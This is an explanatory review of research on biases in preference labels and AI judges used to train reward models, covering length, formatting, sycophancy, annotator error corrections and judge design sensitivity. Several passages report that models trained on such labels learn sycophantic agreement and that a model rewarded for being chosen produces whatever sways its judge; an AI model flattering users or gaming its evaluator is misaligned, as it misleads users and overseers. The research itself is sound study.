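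When a computer reverses labels at random, the errors don't depend on what the responses say. Real annotators may make most of their errors in favour of the longer or more confident response, which would make those errors systematic. Accuracy on held-out labels can't reveal this, because those labels contain the same errors, and a reward model that has learned to favour length will even score higher for it.

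Wu also trained a reward model after reversing half of the labels at random, which left them with no information about what people prefer. The model still ranked responses partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. (Wu compares this with 0.16 for the clean model, but that figure is an ordinary correlation, and the ordinary correlation for the model trained on random labels ended up at 0.15.) This tendency can't have come from the annotators' preferences, so a reward model's higher scores for long responses don't prove that annotators preferred them.

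### From a small pull to a large change

Ferrara and colleagues studied the second case by planting a bias of known size. They added a signature to each response in a public dataset, using first names that people associate with women or men and with Black or white Americans. Sixty simulated annotators, biased towards some of the names, then chose between the responses. The researchers trained two language models on these choices with DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

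During training, the smaller model's probability of using a woman's name rose from about 50 per cent to 96 per cent, and its probability of using a name associated with Black Americans rose from about 50 per cent to 99 per cent. Yet when a pair differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white Americans, the annotators had chosen the version with the Black-associated name only about 67 per cent of the time.

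A moderate score advantage can have such a large effect because training makes higher-scoring responses more likely, and adding a name is an easy way to raise the score. In theory, a score advantage of c for a feature multiplies the odds that it appears by e^(c/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. An advantage of 0.7, which corresponds to the 67 per cent, would multiply the odds by about 1,100 if β were 0.1. The actual odds rose about a hundredfold.

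Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, in which 227 real annotators made 30,847 choices. Annotators preferred responses at least 1.5 times as long as the alternative about 73 per cent of the time, and they preferred responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, to those without it about as often. After training, the smaller model's responses were 96 tokens (words or parts of words) longer and the larger model's were 68 tokens longer, up from about 300. But the share of responses with formatting hardly changed. Similar imbalances in the labels can evidently have very different effects on behaviour, so developers have to examine the trained model as well as the data.

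Unlike the planted names, length may sometimes be a good reason to prefer a response. MultiPref can show that training made responses longer, but not that it made them too long.

### What predicts the labels in seven datasets

Planting a bias requires knowing what to look for, but *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search for features that nobody has named in advance. For each pair of responses, a program converts each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A second program, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model then puts the features into words, and a regression estimates how much each one changes a response's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

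The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured about two thirds of the predictive power of an ordinary reward model. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
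| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

People tended to prefer direct answers and structured formatting in every dataset, but most preferences were specific to a dataset, and some reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single reward model has to fit contradictory labels.

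These differences may reflect real preferences, since people on Reddit may like jokes more than crowdworkers do. The datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. But PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment had one model write four responses that expressed different values. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can only measure preferences about things that vary between the responses. Annotators can't show that they like jokes, for example, if none of the responses are funny.

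The sustainability result shows that a reward model could also go wrong when the labels are right. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so they probably didn't reject responses about sustainability out of hostility to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The annotators had good reason to reject those responses, but a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even when a user asks about it.

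The features are only correlated with the labels, but for refusals the researchers also tested for an effect on the reward model. They reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels in which people had most clearly preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The original model had therefore learned to score refusals low largely from labels like these. This isn't an artifact of the labelling procedure either, since the visitors presumably wanted what they had asked for, but that doesn't settle whether to train on their preference.

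### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong or to flatter them, raises the same difficulty. Agreeing with a correct statement isn't sycophantic, so counting how often the more agreeable response wins is not enough to measure it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI judge assess how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

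| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In these rows, that holds for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but on Chatbot Arena the gap was larger for invalid claims than for valid ones.

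They attribute some of the variation to the annotators' roles. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, Chatbot Arena's visitors voted on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment was designed to collect diverse values. The responses matter too. In 70 per cent of the Community Alignment pairs, both responses were equally agreeable, so agreeableness could make little difference overall. But those ties don't explain the whole difference, because when we exclude such pairs from all three datasets, the more agreeable response won 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

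An audit of this kind can also miss the source of a learned behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found no obvious examples of sycophantic agreement in a preference dataset from which a model had learned it. Agreement of any kind was slightly rarer in the chosen responses (5.93 per cent) than in the rejected ones (6.41 per cent). The researchers suspect that many pairs each contribute a little to the effect. Even where agreement does predict the labels, the cause of sycophancy can be uncertain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation method.

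### Training on one procedure and testing on another

More labels of the same kind can't separate a shared bias from a preference, so a useful test needs another source of evidence, such as a second labelling procedure. If a reward model learns only what people value, it should do equally well whichever procedure people use to judge its results.

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo for both. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses by the Alpaca chatbot. People compared the picked responses with those of an older OpenAI model on 553 instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

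| Labels used for training | Gain when people made choices | Gain when people gave ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Each reward model scored higher than the other under the procedure that had produced its training labels. The ratings-trained model led by only 0.7 points under ratings, which is far too small a lead to be reliable with 553 instructions. The main finding is therefore that the clear advantage of training on choices disappeared when people gave ratings. The two models also used different training formulas, but the researchers report that the pattern remained when they converted the ratings into choices. Because an AI supplied the training labels, the experiment doesn't show that human labels would have the same effect.

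*Annotation Sensitivity*, also from 2023, studied human labels, though the task was to classify tweets. The researchers randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen layouts and trained classifiers on the labels from each. Annotators who marked hate speech and offensive language on a single screen called 51.6 per cent of the tweets offensive, compared with between 54.4 and 59.0 per cent in the layouts that put the questions on separate screens.

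The classifiers learned the difference. Those trained on the four separate-screen layouts agreed with each other about which tweets were offensive at 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but with the single-screen classifier at only 0.68 to 0.75. Yet classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts. Perhaps the layouts mainly changed how readily people called a tweet offensive and how carefully they read, rather than creating patterns useful only within one layout.

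In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on people's ratings of images from 1 to 5 and another on their choices, then used each to train an image generator. They preferred the images from the generator trained with ratings and adopted ratings for their final system. However, they support this preference only with sample images. The instructions also differed, because annotators who made choices had to put faithfulness to the prompt first, while those who gave ratings judged only visual quality and realism.

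In a cleaner test, the developer would randomly assign annotators to give either ratings or choices for the same pairs, and hold out some of each kind of label. After converting the ratings to choices, the developer would train one reward model on each kind, using equal numbers of labels, and test both models on both held-out sets. If each model did better on labels from the procedure it was trained on, part of what it had learned would be specific to that procedure. Like triangulation, this test would miss a bias common to both procedures.

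### Changing one feature at a time

Another approach is to change one feature of a response and compare how people and reward models judge the change. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote the result without that feature, so that both versions were model rewrites. Three people compared the versions in each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored them.

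The reward models chose the version with list formatting about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority of people on only 12.6 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The models' preference for lists therefore looks like a real human preference that they learned, but their preference for jargon doesn't.

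The reward models may have learned to favour jargon from their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators preferred it 54.4 per cent of the time. But people were less favourable to jargon when it was the main difference between two responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features usually occur together in ordinary data. Experts use technical terms, for example, so annotators may have been choosing expertise while the reward models learned to reward the terms.

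Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because a majority vote of three people measures preferences imprecisely. The rewritten responses can also be cruder than what a chatbot would normally produce. In one example, a response about exercise praises the user's "insightful question", and someone who objects to that might still enjoy subtler flattery.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models for length bias without deciding how much people should like length. It uses school mathematics questions, for which a model can make a correct answer much longer without making it wrong. It requires only that extra words never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. This test is easy to apply where answers can be checked, but it can't determine which of two good letters of condolence is too long.

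### Asking annotators to reconsider

Developers can take questions like that back to the annotators. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the value a person would assign after taking in all the relevant information from the value implied by their label, which depends on what they noticed. If a preference disappears when the annotator looks more closely, the label was a poor guide to what they value.

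Suppose an annotator chose a 400-word response over a 200-word rival. An editor cuts the longer response to 200 words, keeping all its points, and the annotator compares the two again. If the annotator still prefers the edited response, it didn't need the extra length to win. If the rival now wins, the extra words made the difference. The developer can then show the annotator the long and short versions of the first response, explain that they make the same points, and ask which one they would rather receive. An annotator who still wants the longer version, perhaps because it explains each step, has a preference worth learning, while one who wants the shorter version probably made the original choice for a reason they don't endorse.

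As with the review screen described earlier, the developer should show some unedited pairs again for comparison. The developer could also withhold the explanation from a random half of the annotators, because telling people that two versions make the same points may suggest that the shorter one is the right answer.

### When length matters to the user

Not every link between length and preference is an artifact. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which balancing the training data by length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. The balancing had removed at least some information that helped predict people's choices.

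A preference for short answers may be just as real. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects Chatbot Arena votes in which visitors preferred a response to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Some of the shorter responses may have won because they were more accurate, not because they were short, but the votes can still be used to test whether a reward model favours length regardless of what people want. Tastes in format vary too. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority.

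Developers could test whether annotators have a reason for favouring a certain answer length by varying the user's situation. Half the annotators might read that the user is in a pharmacy and wants to know the maximum dose of a painkiller, and the other half that the user is writing a leaflet about the drug. All of them would then choose between a one-line answer and a full page. If the first group chooses the one-line answer and the second the full page, both are judging what the user needs. If both groups choose the full page equally often, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

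## Can bias be corrected after the labels are collected?

A developer can't always go back to the annotators, because the labels may be years old or may come from website visitors who left no contact details. The developer can still train the reward model to rely less on the labels that are probably biased.

### How far to trust a choice

The usual tool is the rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula:

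P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B. Annotators should choose A 88 per cent of the time if β is 1, but only 55 per cent of the time if β is 0.1. (β is the inverse of the noise q in Khorasani and colleagues' formula.) An annotator with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative β tends to choose the response with the lower score.

In training, β controls how strongly a label affects the scores. When two responses have equal scores, a label with a β of 0.1 pushes them apart a tenth as hard as a label with a β of 1. Correcting a bias requires β to differ between labels, because giving every label the same β changes little. The reward model can compensate: if the developer halves a shared β, the best-fitting score differences double and the order of the responses stays the same.

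### Choices that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each choice. An AI judge reads the prompt, the responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula for β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05. With settings like these, the method comes close to keeping some labels and ignoring the rest.

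Both experiments used questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including anchoring, the sunk cost fallacy and neglect of base rates. The CogBias dataset has about 29,000 cases on 29 biases, after the researchers left out stereotyping.

Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then generated labels instead of collecting them from people. In these labels, the biased answer usually won three times out of four. The judge for BRU was GPT-5.2, which gave the biased answer the higher D in 98 per cent of pairs. The judge for CogBias was a small Mistral model, which compared the two answers in both orders. It got some biases systematically backwards, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide where to reverse its verdicts. After this correction, it was right in 82 per cent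 of validation pairs.

The researchers trained reward models on these labels, then used the reward models to train another small Mistral model. The table shows how often that model answered correctly on CogBias. Before this training, it did so 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
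| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did as badly as 1, as expected if a fixed β mainly rescales the scores. Choosing β at random for each question didn't help either. On BRU, the model was correct 49 per cent of the time with the adjusted β and 9 to 10 per cent with a fixed one, though the test had only 21 questions.

### Why not discard the whole question?

Discarding every question likely to provoke a bias would be simpler, but it would also remove the answers of people who avoided the mistake. In a well-known problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, yet most people choose it. Someone with statistical training who chooses the first gives the developer a particularly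 useful label.

Suppose three annotators choose the feminist bank teller and one chooses the bank teller, which is the correct answer. If β is 0.05 for each biased choice and 0.95 for the correct one, the initial pull towards the correct answer is 0.95, against 0.15 for the biased one. If β is 0.05 for the whole question, the pull towards the correct answer falls to 0.05, and the pull towards the biased answer is still stronger at 0.15.

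Horter and colleagues compared the two approaches on BRU. The trained model was correct 54.6 per cent of the time when β depended on the choice, 9.4 per cent when β depended only on the question, and 9.9 per cent when β was fixed. BRU was a hard test for the question-only approach because every question in it is meant to provoke a bias. That approach might do better on an ordinary dataset, where many questions don't provoke one.

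### How much did the labels contribute?

The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Setting β for each choice, instead of using a fixed β, raised the share of correct answers by over 80 points for the 21 CogBias biases on which the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate. The gain was at most 1 point for the four biases on which the judge was below 55 per cent accurate.

In the main experiment, only a quarter of the annotators' labels were correct, while the judge was right about 82 per cent of pairs. A developer with such a judge could discard the labels and train on the judge's own choices. Horter and colleagues didn't report how well that works, so their results don't show that adjusting β is better than replacing the annotators.

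The questions also had correct answers, which the researchers used to choose k and θ for CogBias. Many of the biases concern probability or past costs, where a judge can find the mistake by logic, but a judge can't show by logic that someone chose a letter of condolence for the wrong reason. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They argue in defence that the method applies only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence doesn't obviously cover correcting a preference for long or friendly responses.

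### Correcting for annotators and known features

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each response, and that the difference between the two biases in a comparison is drawn independently from a logistic distribution centred on zero. Under this derivation, annotators can be biased, but not in a shared direction.

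Developers can relax this assumption by estimating how reliable each annotator is or by correcting for a feature they already suspect of biasing the labels. The table compares these approaches with setting β for each choice.

| Correction | What the developer needs | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A β for each choice | A judge's estimate of bias | The judge can recognise bias from the text and the choice |
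| A β for each annotator | A record of who gave each label, and many labels per person | Annotators share the same values, and most are reliable |
| An adjustment for a feature | A measure of the feature, such as length | The developer knows how much of its effect is unwanted |

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its β runs from −1 for an annotator who reverses their answers to 1 for an ideal annotator. The algorithm alternates between estimating the annotators' reliability from the scores and estimating the scores from the labels, giving reliable annotators more influence. Suppose an annotator judges ten pairs of responses, and the two responses in each pair have scores one point apart. The annotator's best-fitting β is 0.85 if they choose the higher-scoring response seven times, 0 if they choose it five times, and −0.85 if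 they choose it three times.

Shejole and colleagues report that the method outperformed several others, even with many spammers. But it can't correct a bias that most annotators share. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators always choose the longer response and the other 30 judge the content. The estimated scores will mostly follow length. If length and quality are unrelated, the 30 who judge the content will agree with those scores about half the time, so the method will classify them as spammers.

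The third approach works well for screen position. In an earlier example, annotators chose A 82 per cent of the time when it was on the left and 62 per cent when it was on the right. These shares imply that A led by 1.5 points on the left and 0.5 on the right. Averaging the two gives A a lead of 1 point without the position effect, and being on the left adds 0.5. Shejole and colleagues describe two more elaborate versions. FactorBT assumes that an annotator sometimes judges the items and sometimes follows an irrelevant feature, such as position. BARP adds each evaluator's bias towards a group of items to the score difference.

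Length is harder to correct for because some of the extra text may be useful. In the previous section's example, annotators favoured B by 0.2 points, and B's extra 200 words accounted for 0.6 points of its score. If all of that is bias, the developer should subtract 0.6, which puts A ahead by 0.4. If only half is bias, A leads by 0.1, and if none of it is, B is better. A regression can estimate the 0.6 points but not how much of that is bias.

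### Two explanations for the same choices

This problem doesn't go away with a better formula. The two annotators below behave identically:

| | A's value minus B's | β | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A and usually chooses what they prefer | +1 | 1 | 73% |
| Prefers B and usually chooses what they don't prefer | −1 | −1 | 73% |

If we reverse every score and the sign of every annotator's β, all the predicted choices stay the same, which *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) calls a global sign-reversal ambiguity. The reversed explanation fits Horter and colleagues' main simulation, in which the correct answer lost three times out of four. The information that the majority was wrong came from the judge, not from the labels.

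Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we couldn't infer what someone wants from their behaviour alone, even if we knew what they would do in every situation. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the planner might ignore the reward and always produce the observed actions. Ferrara and colleagues' proof about length, described earlier, is a similar but much less general result about a particular kind of bias.

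Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between explanations that fit a person's behaviour equally well by preferring the simplest, because some of the simplest are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows a fixed set of rules. Another is that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. A realistic explanation has to include many details about human error, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for wine or chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions (assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational), which behaviour alone can't supply.

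One objection is that the same argument would imply that physicists can't find useful laws, because a law that lists every event would also explain the history of the universe. Yet physicists do find useful laws by looking for simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that useless explanations are close to the simplest possible, but their case that the realistic explanation is more complicated is mostly informal, so the realistic explanation might still be the simplest.

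The objection somewhat weakens the general claim, but it offers little help to a developer. The explanations "annotators value length" and "length distracts annotators" are about equally simple, so a developer can't decide how much to subtract for length by choosing the simpler one.

Evidence about how people reach their choices might help correct bias. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out that her hand is probably better than her opponent Bob's. Or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his behaviour that his hand is stronger. Her call fits both explanations, but the steps in her reasoning could distinguish them. A record of what annotators read could similarly help explain their labels, though someone would still have to interpret it, since an annotator who skips the end of a response may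 be careless or may already have found a fatal error.

### What a varied procedure can add

A developer can get some of the missing information by varying how the question is asked. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40 per cent give permission, compared with 65 per cent when they have to opt out.

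Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and the default only pushes people towards the default option. Then 40 per cent would give permission under either policy, 35 per cent would refuse under either, and the default sways the other 25 per cent. Among customers whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 40 out of 75, or 53 per cent, prefer to give permission. The company can calculate this even though each customer chooses only once.

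The same calculation works for screen position. Suppose annotators choose A 90 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 60 per cent when it is on the right. Then 60 per cent choose A in either position, 10 per cent choose B in either position, and 30 per cent choose whichever is on the left. Among the annotators who choose the same response in either position, 86 per cent prefer A. If the developer randomised the positions and averaged the results, A's share would be 75 per cent, because the annotators swayed by position would split evenly and pull the average towards 50 per cent.

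We can't tell from these figures what the swayed annotators prefer, so the share of all annotators who prefer A could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent. It would be risky to assume that the swayed annotators have the same preferences as the rest. In Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining the scheme. The estimate also depends on the error model. The earlier correction, which adds a fixed amount to the score of the left-hand response, gives 79 per cent from the same two figures.

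The method also requires outside information, namely that position has nothing to do with what people want. As with triangulation, varying one part of the procedure can't reveal a bias that is present in every version.

Goldin and Reck also suggest varying something that changes how easily people are swayed but not what they want, such as time pressure. A developer could give a random half of the annotators more time and see whether position affects their choices less. The difference between the two halves would be evidence of what the annotators who became harder to sway with extra time prefer. The first calculation leaves out these annotators, among others.

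### Can an error model replace a missing preference?

Researchers can already add parameters for each annotator and each item to their error models, and could extend the models to fit whatever inconsistencies they find. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but argue that richer models are not enough because different kinds of response need different treatment. A constructed preference may contain useful information as long as the wording stays the same, but a non-attitude contains none, so the developer can only exclude it.

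They also argue that standard error models are poorly suited to their finding that inconsistent annotators gave lower harm scores. But if that finding partly reflects differences in how strict annotators are, as suggested earlier, an error model could include a parameter for strictness.

An error model can represent a non-attitude by setting β to zero, which has the same effect as excluding the label. But this doesn't reveal what the annotator would have preferred. If nobody has a view on how a chatbot should answer some political question, the reward model will still score the answers using patterns it learned from other prompts. The developer could then mistake those scores for public opinion.

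Setting β close to zero can be worse than excluding the label. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying a doubtful label's penalty by a weight, which has a different effect from lowering its β. Suppose people with no real preference between two responses choose the longer one 73 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the best-fitting score difference is still 1, but other data can override it more easily. With a β of 0.1, the best-fitting difference rises to 10, because under the formula such unreliable people would lean that way only if the longer response were much better. Other labels on the pair may prevent this increase, as the correct choices with a high β did in Horter and colleagues' simulation. If all the labels on a pair are doubtful, a low weight is safer than a low β.

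Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels with their diagnostics would improve a reward model. Horter and colleagues' experiments don't answer this either, since they simulated people who made particular mistakes, not people who had no preference. A developer could test filtering directly by comparing it with removing labels at random, as proposed earlier for the review screen. The developer shouldn't apply the same filter to the test labels, because the model trained on filtered labels could then score higher only because the same people's views were missing from both sets.

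## Do AI judges have the same biases?

A developer can replace human annotators with an AI judge instead of correcting the annotators' labels. AI judges already supply much of the preference data used for training, and a reward model can learn their biases as easily as it learns people's.

AI judges are also much cheaper to test than people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists one widely used judge, GPT-4o-mini, at $0.15 per million input tokens. Asking it about the same 1,000-token comparison 50 times would cost less than a cent, plus a little for the output. A judge also has no memory of earlier calls, so it can't repeat an answer from memory, as a person might in a retest.

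### Style affects choices more than scores

When people's ratings and choices disagree, it is usually impossible to tell which is wrong. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave AI judges a task with a right answer. The judges had to consider only whether responses followed three formatting rules, which software could check. Both responses in each pair followed all three rules, so the right answer was a tie, but one response was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of pairs, but when they had to choose between them, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent.

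A second experiment used ordinary questions. After a judge chose between two responses, another model rewrote the losing response in one of the three styles without changing its facts. The table shows how often the judge then preferred the rewritten response.

| Style of the rewrite | Preference reversed, choices | Preference reversed, scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
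| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Some of these reversals may have been justified, because the rewriting model was stronger than several of the models that wrote the originals and may have improved them. A neutral rewrite would show how much of the effect comes from style. Coarse scores may also hide small preferences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, however, when the responses that broke a formatting rule were more assertive, judges could still identify them by scoring but became much less accurate when choosing between responses.

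*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had described the same weakness a year earlier. It tested AI judges on pairs in which the worse response looked good but didn't follow the instruction. GPT-3.5 picked the better response in 36 per cent of these pairs when it chose between the two responses and in 52 per cent when it scored them. For the stronger GPT-4o, the gap was 2 points (86 and 88 per cent). On ordinary pairs, choosing was more accurate than scoring. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, the judge's explanation had correctly described what was wrong with the response it chose.

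Their remedy was to have the judge assess each response separately, then read both assessments before choosing. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 68 to 78 per cent, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67 to 64 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed on either kind of pair.

### Do choices invent a winner?

If a judge scores two responses almost equally but still picks one, the choice may be arbitrary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge pairs of good responses to 29 tasks. Each model made 50 choices per pair and scored each response 50 times. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet only 13.6 per cent of choices went against the majority for their pair. Yagubyan concludes that choices can exaggerate very small differences.

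The score differences were small, but some were probably real. One judge's repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the average of 50 scores has a standard error of 0.6/√50, or about 0.085. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.12. Chance alone would therefore produce an average gap of about 0.1, and the observed gaps were two to four times that. Yagubyan tested whether one model's responses scored higher across all 29 tasks and found no significant difference, but that test could miss real differences on individual tasks if each model wrote the better response to about half of them. The responses also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for scores to differ.

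*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives stronger evidence that choices can contain information that scores lack. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both responses the same score in 60 per cent of 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 of these tied pairs, one response had a higher reference score in the benchmark. When GPT-5 had to choose between the two, it picked that response 78.5 per cent of the time. Speech judges can show the same pattern. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one judge gave about 85 per cent of recordings the same score after silence was added, but chose the version with added silence only 7 per cent of the time.

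Asking a judge to choose between responses therefore seems better for comparing ordinary responses, while asking for scores seems safer when a response may be designed to impress. Training can lead a model to write such responses, because a model rewarded for being chosen will produce more of whatever sways the judge.

### Repeating the task or redesigning it

An AI judge's answers can be consistent across repeated runs and still depend on how the developer sets up the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using twelve task designs that a researcher might reasonably choose. The designs varied in whether the models answered the two questions together (in either order) or separately, whether they saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether they reported their confidence.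 Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

A model's typical agreement with itself, corrected for chance, was 0.91 when the design stayed the same and 0.76 when it changed. Random error doesn't explain the drop, because the comparison between designs used each model's most common answer over three runs, which removes some of that error. The models labelled between 14.5 and 53 per cent of tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and the design.

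People labelled the same tweets in the earlier experiment on screen layouts. The share they called offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across layouts. For the models, it was 4.6 points across the designs that didn't ask for confidence. The figures for hate speech were 2.7 for people and 5.1 for the models. The models were therefore 1.4 to 1.9 times as sensitive to design as people, although the two sets of designs weren't the same.

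The direction of the effect could also differ between people and models, and from one model to another. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled as offensive by 6 points, but raised the share for models by 2.7 points. Grouping the tweets raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. A developer therefore can't predict from a pilot with people, or even with another model, how a change in the task will affect a judge's labels.

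The models' reported confidence was not a reliable warning either. Asking for a confidence rating changed the labels, and all seven models reported lower confidence when given the same tweets in groups. The experiment didn't involve preferences between responses, and nobody trained a model on the labels, so how these changes would affect a reward model is unknown.

### Anchoring without partial knowledge

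*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gave gpt-oss-120B anchors before asking it to estimate quantities. It measured the effect with an index that is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the answer moves as far as the anchor does. People typically score about 0.49. The model scored exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, such as those involving made-up commodities.

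Bose points out that the second result may not be a bias. Nobody knows anything about an invented commodity, so the number in the question is the only evidence available, and using it is reasonable. The model did not show the human pattern, in which people know something about the answer but the anchor still shifts their estimates. But the experiment included no questions on which the model had partial knowledge, so the model might show that pattern too.

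Judging a response is closer to partial knowledge, since the judge can read the response but has no answer to look up. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested for anchoring by having eight LLM judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation, that the researchers had drawn at random from below 4.

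The earlier score lowered the ratings of seven of the eight judges. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Calling the text a revision may account for some of the drop. For one text, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This looks more like a response to the information that someone had found fault with the text than a pull towards the earlier score. For another text, however, GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score.

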